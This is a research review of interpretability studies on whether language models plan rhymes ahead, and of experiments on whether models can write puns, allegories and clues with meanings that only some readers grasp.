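Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the small model Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their test for being part of a plan. The test required that the feature point to a specific later word, and that suppressing it change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text.

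The circuit that produced "habit" looked much like what Anthropic had expected to find in Claude. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final position, where the two kinds of evidence combined. The result reflects this, since "habit" rhymes and has something to do with compulsion, but "crunchy" doesn't really describe a habit.

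Gemma 2 2B did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma because a "1" had to come later in the same command. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead. So it can prepare for a later token, but apparently didn't for this rhyme. The researchers' criteria require a plan for a particular word, though, and could miss one that specified only a sound.

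### Steering towards another rhyme

In January 2026, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, published a much broader test, covering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, an intervention that adds a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state. To steer from words like "brick" to words like "pain", they averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

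$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{brick}}\big).$$

For 20 pairs of rhymes, they added $v$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and checked how the second line ended.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

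One of their first lines describes a house built of "reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continued it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered at the newline, the model instead favoured "enduring sun and rain", so the words just before the rhyme also changed. In four examples like this, copying the outputs of only two attention heads from the steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect. Those heads attended to the last word of the first line and to the newline.

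Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters. Their success with the last word doesn't establish that, because steering at "brick" changes the sound the second line has to match, much as replacing the word in the prompt would. A model that computed the rhyme only at the final position, by attending back to the first line, would also produce the new rhyme.

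Their regeneration test is better evidence. They removed the first line and the rhyming word, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the last word again. If the model had written the line to suit its rhyme, words with that rhyme should appear more often than chance, and they did in all the models. But topic could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, and a second line about the night may well end in "light" or "bright" without any planning. Their estimate of chance, based on how often other rhymes appeared, doesn't rule this out.

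### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, April 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. It requires a representation that causes the model to produce a specific later word or concept (forward planning) and also to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In the paper's simplest example, "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

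They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always predicted "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and strengthening features like these made models more likely to correctly predict "an" where they had failed. This is planning by the stricter standard, but only one word ahead.

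The result was different for couplets. When the first line ended in "stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second with "laid", but it showed little sign of a plan when it began that line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention to the end of the first line. This brought over features for the sound of the rhyme, apparently stored as separate vowel and consonant parts, which stayed active until the model wrote "laid". This method is somewhere between planning and improvising, because the model retrieves the sound before it writes the last word but after it has written much of the line.

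Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models by weakening the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the steered model complete each. The new rhyme was equally likely after either, so the earlier words in the steered line didn't seem to lead to it any better than those in the original.

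Both studies included Qwen3 models but reached different conclusions about backward planning, at least partly because their tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model could get the new rhyme directly from the altered states, whatever the second line contained. A second line that only weakly suggested its rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

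Short stock phrases may explain some of that leaning. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered ordinary prose with such features, larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase that suited the word. Planning the last few words of a line in this way would help a model in the regeneration test, even if it had not chosen an ending when it began the line.

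### Where the rhyme can be read and where it matters

Rhymes also show that models can encode information without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The probes predicted the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, they did so better from the newline before that line than from the line's first word. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

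For the patching, they used pairs of first lines whose last words have similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". Copying a state from one line to the other therefore changed the sound to be matched much more than the sense. After one successful patch from "fear" into the "fright" line, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

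| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the Qwen and Llama models, a probe could predict the rhyme from the model's state at the newline, but changing that state made almost no difference to the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline state may contain the rhyme simply because the newline attends to the word before it. Later words can still get the rhyme from that word directly.

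In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that the last word of the line controlled the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30, that word lost most of its influence and the newline after it gained influence. At layer 33, patching the newline changed the rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the word to the newline. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

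The model can also rhyme without attending to the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the newline in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the last word instead, and failed only when they blocked both.

Ma and Rui call a position a "causally active planning site" if patching it redirects the rhyme. A site could meet that definition by storing only "must rhyme with fear", even if the model has not chosen a final word and the site has no effect on the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues tried steering models at the newline towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other, so success would require a plan for a particular word. Steering raised the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude seems to plan particular words, but the evidence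 that open models do so is weaker than the evidence that they plan a sound.

### Model size and model family

Jacopin tested whether the Claude result extends to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the newline. Steering there had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In Gemma 2 2B, the word meant to end the line became its first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," and the rhyme stayed the same. In a test that doesn't depend on finding the right features, Jacopin also replaced the model's whole newline state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed. Jacopin treats this as a limit on which models the Claude result applies to, rather than a refutation of it.

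Size can't fully explain why some models respond to changes at the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B hardly do. Something in the design or training of particular models must also matter, but none of these studies identifies it. Comparisons based on steering are also inexact. When Jacopin repeated Maar's method, the steering vector had a length of 4 in a small Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 can produce interventions of very different sizes. Patching experiments, which use no multiplier, also showed that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models.

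### Why a rhyme is not a second message

In all these models, sound and sense together determine the choice of a single word with one meaning. Rhyme limits which words can carry a message, but it doesn't add a second message as a pun or subtext does. If the carrot couplet ended in "bunny" instead of "rabbit", it would stop rhyming but still describe the same hunger. If the photon in the airport joke said "I'm travelling without bags", the joke would lose one of its two meanings.

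Rhyme planning could still be useful for writing puns. A writer who wants to end on "travelling light" has to mention a photon and some luggage first, and Claude's change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" shows a little of that preparation. But a plan for a pun would have to preserve two meanings, rather than the one needed for "rabbit", and both would have to influence the words before it. Researchers could look for this in a couplet about a balding rabbit that ends in "hare". They would remove "hair" from the model's state at the newline and check whether the baldness disappears from the line while the rabbit stays.

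## Whether models can write short texts that carry several meanings

A hidden state can contain far more information than the token a model chooses from it. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). It usually carries far fewer, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before. The hidden state has thousands of numbers. Even if a model encodes the grammar of a remark, its two meanings and how each listener will take it, a ten-word line can express only a little of this.

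### What a short text can transmit

For two messages $M_1$ and $M_2$, a text $Y$ and a context $C$ that the writer and reader share,

$$I(M_1, M_2; Y \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid M_1, M_2, C) \le H(Y \mid C).$$

The left side is the information the text gives about the two messages together. $H(Y \mid C)$ is the text's average surprisal for someone who knows the context, so a text that the reader could have predicted word for word transmits nothing. The term after the minus sign measures how much the wording can still vary once the writer has settled on the messages, such as between "big" and "large". Because this term can't be negative, the information about the messages can't exceed $H(Y \mid C)$.

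A short text can still bring much more to mind than it transmits, because the reader supplies the context. Suppose there are four pictures, one each of a turkey, a snail, a lighthouse and a violin. A sender picks one at random and gives the same clue to a stranger and to a friend who knows a story in which Rosa burns the Thanksgiving turkey and her brother walks out. Identifying one picture out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

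| Clue for the turkey | What the friend learns | What the stranger learns |
|---|---|---|
| "A turkey" | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| "Rosa's dinner" | 2 bits | 1 bit (turkey or snail) |
| "Poor Rosa" | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The clue "Poor Rosa" may remind the friend of the smoke, the quarrel and the empty chair, even though it mentions none of them, because the friend already knows the story.

A sender normally needs more clues to choose from to convey a second message. If the sender also wants to tell the friend whether last night's party went well, there are eight combinations of picture and party. That takes 3 bits, so the sender needs at least eight different clues. The second message adds fewer bits if one message helps to predict the other, or if the reader could nearly have guessed it. The candle remark needs to give only a small hint, because the friend already knows what the speaker thinks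 of scented candles. The number of bits is therefore rarely the main obstacle to subtext. The writer has to know what each reader knows, and choose words that mean more to one of them than to the other.

### A game that rewards hints

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether models can write clues like "Poor Rosa". Its main game, Visual Allusions, takes its rules from the board game *Dixit*. In each round, one player, the storyteller, secretly picks a picture from a hand of cards and writes a clue for it. The other players each add a picture of their own that fits the clue. The game shuffles the pictures, and everyone except the storyteller votes on which one was the storyteller's.

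If some but not all of the other players guess correctly, the storyteller and each player who guessed right score 3 points. If everyone or no one guesses correctly, the storyteller scores nothing and the others get 2 points each. Players also get a point for each vote their own picture receives, and the game ends when someone reaches 30 points. The prompt included these rules and a request for a clue that was neither too obvious nor too obscure.

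The pictures were surreal paintings from an image generator. Seven models played 100 four-player games, and these are the results for four of them:

| Storyteller | Everyone guessed | No one guessed | Some guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 3% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 3% | 23% |

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that models are strongly biased towards literal communication. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, but the smaller Gemma 3 gave fewer obvious clues, so the bias doesn't always weaken as models become more capable.

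Some of the successful clues were probably lucky. If each of the three guessers has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the chance that some but not all are right is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p).$$

Everyone guessed Gemini 2.5 Pro's picture correctly 59% of the time, which corresponds to a $p$ of 0.84. With that value, the formula predicts that some but not all of the guessers would be right in 40% of cases, and the actual figure was 38%. For GPT-5, it predicts 25%, compared with an actual 24%. The models could have got these scores by writing fairly easy clues that a guesser sometimes missed, without predicting who would understand them.

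Ahuja and colleagues compare the storytelling scores with a maximum of about 11 points per game, which requires every clue to divide the guessers. A fairer target is about 8 points, because $3p(1-p)$ is never more than 75% and a storyteller who knows nothing about how the guessers differ could expect at most that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 and GPT-5 averaged 2.6, so both had a lot of room to improve.

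An obvious clue can also have two meanings. GPT-5 punned on "heads" when it wrote "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a dragon with several heads, but everyone could see which picture it meant. The game therefore tests whether a model can control who understands a clue. That is only part of what a writer needs for subtext, since some double meanings, such as a pun in a newspaper headline, are meant for every reader.

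In a smaller experiment against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, models could remember the last three rounds and learn from their mistakes. The share of obvious clues fell from 92% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 91% to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5's share hardly changed. Two copies of one model are unusually hard to divide with a clue, because they tend to notice the same things.

### Stories that only two players know

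In another version, two copies of a model received the same ten short stories and played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had not received them. Each copy's prompt stated that its partner had also received the stories, and suggested using references that only the partner would recognise. The proportion of obvious clues fell by a relative 30% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model that had given obvious clues in 80% of rounds would still give them in 40% to 56%.

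In one success that closely resembles the Rosa example, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a card with a turkey on it and wrote a clue about an awkward family meeting. The clue referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only Gemini's partner could connect it to the card.

Even with the stories, the models scored only about half of the possible storytelling points. They often found a suitable reference but also gave the picture away, as "Rosa's turkey" would when "Poor Rosa" is enough. In one unsuccessful clue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Fred "says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish". Fred may mean something only to the partner, but mentioning the jellyfish tells everyone what to look for.

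Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models could work out for themselves that another player knew the stories. They gave the stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which played in the same games, and told them about the shared knowledge in only half of the experiment:

| Model | Told that the other knows the stories? | Clues that used a story | Reasoning that showed awareness | Storytelling score |
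|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | no | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when it wasn't told. It kept using the stories, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned that another player might know them. A text can therefore have a meaning that only one reader recognises even if the model didn't plan for that reader. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model has worked out, especially for GPT-5, whose reasoning is available only as a summary.

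The test was also somewhat unfair because, in the version without the information, the prompt described the stories as niche and warned that others might not know them. A player should need good evidence before assuming that others do know them. The models could remember three rounds, so they had some chance to notice a familiar reference in another player's clue, but they apparently made little use of it. People often face the same problem. The speaker in the candle scene might have to infer from a friend's raised eyebrow that the friend remembers an earlier complaint.

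A second game, Attuned, produced less informative results. Each team had its own stories. The sender saw a number on a scale, such as 80 on a scale from "Ephemeral" to "Permanent", and wrote a clue to help a teammate guess it more accurately than the other team. To count as a success, the teammate's guess also had to be within 12.5 points of the number. Senders succeeded only about a third of the time. If the stories made no difference and both teams guessed equally well, the sender's team would be closer about half of the time at most, and some of those guesses could still miss by more than 12.5 points. Senders could therefore have succeeded a third of the time with ordinary clues that meant the same thing to both teams.

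The games had no human players for comparison, and all the models date from 2025.

### What a reader brings to an allegory

Longer texts leave more room for a second meaning, and models can put one there. Ahuja and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 270 fantasy and science-fiction stories about 27 historical events without naming the events. In the one about the Great Depression, a planet's energy network fails and its citizens rush to withdraw their stored energy. The leader puts up barriers that stop trade, and a successor employs idle citizens on huge building projects. When GPT-5 had to choose between the intended event and a plausible alternative, it chose correctly for 99% of the stories.

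The researchers acknowledge that these allegories aren't subtle. They wanted to find out how interpretation depends on the reader, so they gave the same stories to several models with different prompts. Some prompts asked for a critic's analysis. Others asked a historian to determine whether the story alluded to a historical event. They could also include a name for the author or the reader that suited the culture of the event, such as an Indian name for an event in India. The table shows how often two of the models named the right event:

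| Role | Added information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | none | 26% | 62% |
| Critic | author's name | 34% | 70% |
| Critic | reader's name | 29% | 66% |
| Historian | none | 63% | 93% |
| Historian | author's name | 72% | 96% |
| Historian | reader's name | 73% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 26% with the least helpful prompt to 73% with the most helpful. Most of the gain came from asking directly about history, which raised accuracy to 63% without giving any names. The 26% score, from the prompt that asked for a critic's reading, understates what the model could recognise, because a critic can write a good analysis of power and fear in a story without naming the government it is based on, and here that would count as a failure.

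The names had a smaller effect, which is consistent with the limit on information. A name is part of the context $C$ and suggests a country, so the same story fits fewer events. Similarly, human readers use what they know about Orwell and the Soviet Union to interpret *Animal Farm*.

Models were much worse at writing stories with a second meaning for only some readers than at writing allegories that anyone looking for a second meaning could understand. The best model succeeded 22% of the time in a task where one reader had to recognise a story's second meaning and another had to miss it.

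### Puns on demand

Programs have written puns since the 1990s. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins with systems that filled words into fixed templates for riddles. Later systems learned to write a sentence around a chosen word with two senses, and recent ones give large language models examples or step-by-step instructions.

One measure of success in the survey is ambiguity, the uncertainty between two meanings $m_a$ and $m_b$ given the words $w$ in the sentence:

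$$-P(m_a \mid w)\log_2 P(m_a \mid w) - P(m_b \mid w)\log_2 P(m_b \mid w).$$

The first measure reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two meanings are equally likely. A high score alone doesn't identify a pun, since "Sam put down the bat" could also score 1 bit. A second measure, distinctiveness, tests whether different words support each meaning. In the joke about the photon, "photon" supports one sense of "light" and "luggage" supports the other.

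Another measure compares the probabilities of the pun word and the ordinary word it replaces. In "Dentists don't like a hard day at the orifice", readers expect "office" after "a hard day at the", but "dentists" makes "orifice" less odd. Suppose "office" is 1,000 times as likely as "orifice" given only the nearby words, but 30 times as likely given the whole sentence. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are about 10 and 5, and the score is the first divided by the second, or about 2. Higher scores should indicate better puns, because the pun word is surprising after the nearby words but makes sense in the whole sentence.

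According to the survey, language models from 2023 to 2025 are particularly good at puns on one word with two senses, and do better when the prompt supplies related words to include. They also tend to reuse the same pun words, which the survey calls "lazy pun generation", and their jokes are still less funny than people's. Reusing a familiar pun word works well for a model that has seen many puns, and Zangari and Marcuzzo found that models also rely heavily on similarity to known puns when they detect puns. A pun that works may therefore be a remembered one with a few words changed.

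Translation is a better test of whether a model can find a new pun, because the same wordplay rarely exists in the other language. In *Pun Intended*, Taylor, Herbert and Sana (2026) compared three systems for turning English puns into French ones. An expert in translating wordplay judged 42 translations from each system and accepted those that kept at least part of the original meaning and contained a French pun.

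The simplest system prompted a model for a French pun with the same content as the English one, and repeated the prompt up to ten times if a second model detected no pun in the answer. It succeeded 20 times. Another system identified the English pun's two meanings and listed synonyms for each. It then searched for French words that were close to one meaning and sounded like a word for the other, and gave these to the model as suggestions. It succeeded 36 times. The third system used several model "evaluators" to criticise a translation, revised it up to five times, and succeeded 37 times.

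One English sentence was "That makes 144," said Tom, grossly, which puns on "gross", a word for 144 of something. The French version keeps the number but changes the wordplay. Tom says that it makes "douze au carré" (twelve squared), and he says it "carrément", which means "bluntly" but contains the word for "square".

All three systems included instructions to produce puns, so the difference can't be due to the weaker one translating literally for lack of instructions. Taylor and colleagues did see models default to literal translation during development, but the results suggest that models also struggle to find a word that fits both meanings, and that breaking up the search helps. Although the second model had correctly classified over 99% of prepared examples as puns or not, its checks weren't enough, and the human judge rejected more than half of the system's results. Some of the rejected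 results may have been real puns that lost the original meaning. The test was also small, with one person judging 42 examples, although the gap between 20 and 36 is large.

### Explicit themes in model fiction

Stories give models more freedom than games or puns do, but models still tend to explain what their stories mean. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 published short stories and had a model infer a writing prompt from each. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, and it largely agreed with human readers in a check of 240 answers.

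The narrator explicitly commented on the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. A model's story about grief, for example, typically ends with the narrator stating the lesson. Characters debated philosophical questions in 59% of the models' stories and 34% of the human ones. The human stories more often contained a revelation that changes how the reader understands earlier scenes. This is a form of layered meaning, because those scenes have to make sense both before and after the revelation.

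The models named emotions with labels such as "afraid" in 8% of stories, compared with 29% for human authors. In 81% of stories they conveyed feelings mainly through the body, for instance with a tight chest or cold sweat, compared with 38% for people. This follows the advice to show and not tell, but it leaves the reader little to work out, because a tight chest is such a common sign of fear that it is nearly as clear as the word. Many of the models' picture clues also made something obvious without naming it.

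The comparison somewhat favours the human authors, because editors had chosen to publish their stories, while the models worked from a summary. About half of the human narrators also explained the theme, so doing so doesn't by itself distinguish good fiction from bad.

Researchers have rarely asked readers about subtext directly in recent studies. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates tried to tell a model's poems from those of established poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human. Readers could mistake a model's poem for a human one even if it had only one meaning, so this result is weak evidence of whether the poems had a second.

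Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) come closer in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* because they asked readers to justify their choices. Writers from creative writing programmes and three language models imitated well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. When the models worked from a prompt with 20 sample passages, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, but ordinary readers preferred it in only 44%.

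The experts often discussed how images and point of view shaped the meaning, and some criticised passages that explained what the dialogue had already made clear. Ordinary readers more often praised writing for being "easier to follow". Companies use people's ratings to train chat models, so if most raters prefer clear writing, a model can learn to state what a more literary writer would leave out.

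### Missing ability or a trained habit

A model could be too literal because it can't judge what readers will infer. Or it could have that ability but rarely use it, because later training rewarded clear and complete answers. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on instructions may reward literal compliance over exploration. In support, it reports preliminary findings that one model writes very different novels depending on the prompts, how users access it and how they organise the work.

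Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a larger change when they trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of individual authors. The experts now preferred the model's version in 62% of comparisons. The earlier style therefore wasn't a fixed limit of language models, but GPT-4o may not have had the ability all along, since the extra training used several hundred times as much text as the prompts and could have taught it new skills. The comparison also isn't exact, because the prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the later passages came only from GPT-4o imitating 30. In both cases the instructions described the content in detail, so the model didn't have to decide what to leave unsaid.

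A better approach is to follow one model through its training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) does this for fiction and links later training to a narrower range of themes, emotions and styles. It also cites West and Potts, who found that base models do better than their later versions on tasks that need unpredictable writing.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, compared training stages of two small model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, as writers and judges of short stories. Later training made the stories more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, surprisal per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo 2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Average surprisal is an upper limit on a text's entropy, so these stories had less room for any message beyond the expected one. But when the models chose the better of two stories, this later training hardly changed their preference for predictable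 writing. This fits the idea that training changes how a model writes more than what it can recognise as good. However, predictable writing isn't the same as explicit writing, and both models had only 7 billion parameters.

The picture game results are harder to explain by habit alone. Models still mentioned the jellyfish, even though the prompt asked for clues that weren't obvious and the rules gave no points for clues that everyone understood. The pun translations also improved when the system helped to find suitable words, which suggests that models had trouble finding the right words as well as with style. Training may well explain why narrators explain their themes, but models from 2025 also seem to have been poor at predicting what a particular reader would notice.

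Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the storyteller to predict every vote before the others see the clue. If the model predicts that everyone will guess correctly but gives the clue anyway, the problem is how it chooses clues. Wrongly predicting that the strangers will miss the jellyfish would show a problem with predicting readers. The storyteller could also write 20 clues and pick the one it predicts only its partner will understand. It would have to pick before the vote, because one clue in 20 might divide the readers by luck. If this works much better than giving the first clue, the model had the ability but didn't normally use it.

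The same test could compare a base model with its later versions. Base models are bad at following instructions, so researchers would need to show each version a transcript of several completed rounds and have it write the next clue. If the base model more often wrote clues that only the partner understood, later training would be the likely cause of the literal style. If all the versions failed equally, even when they could choose among many clues, the ability was probably missing from the start.
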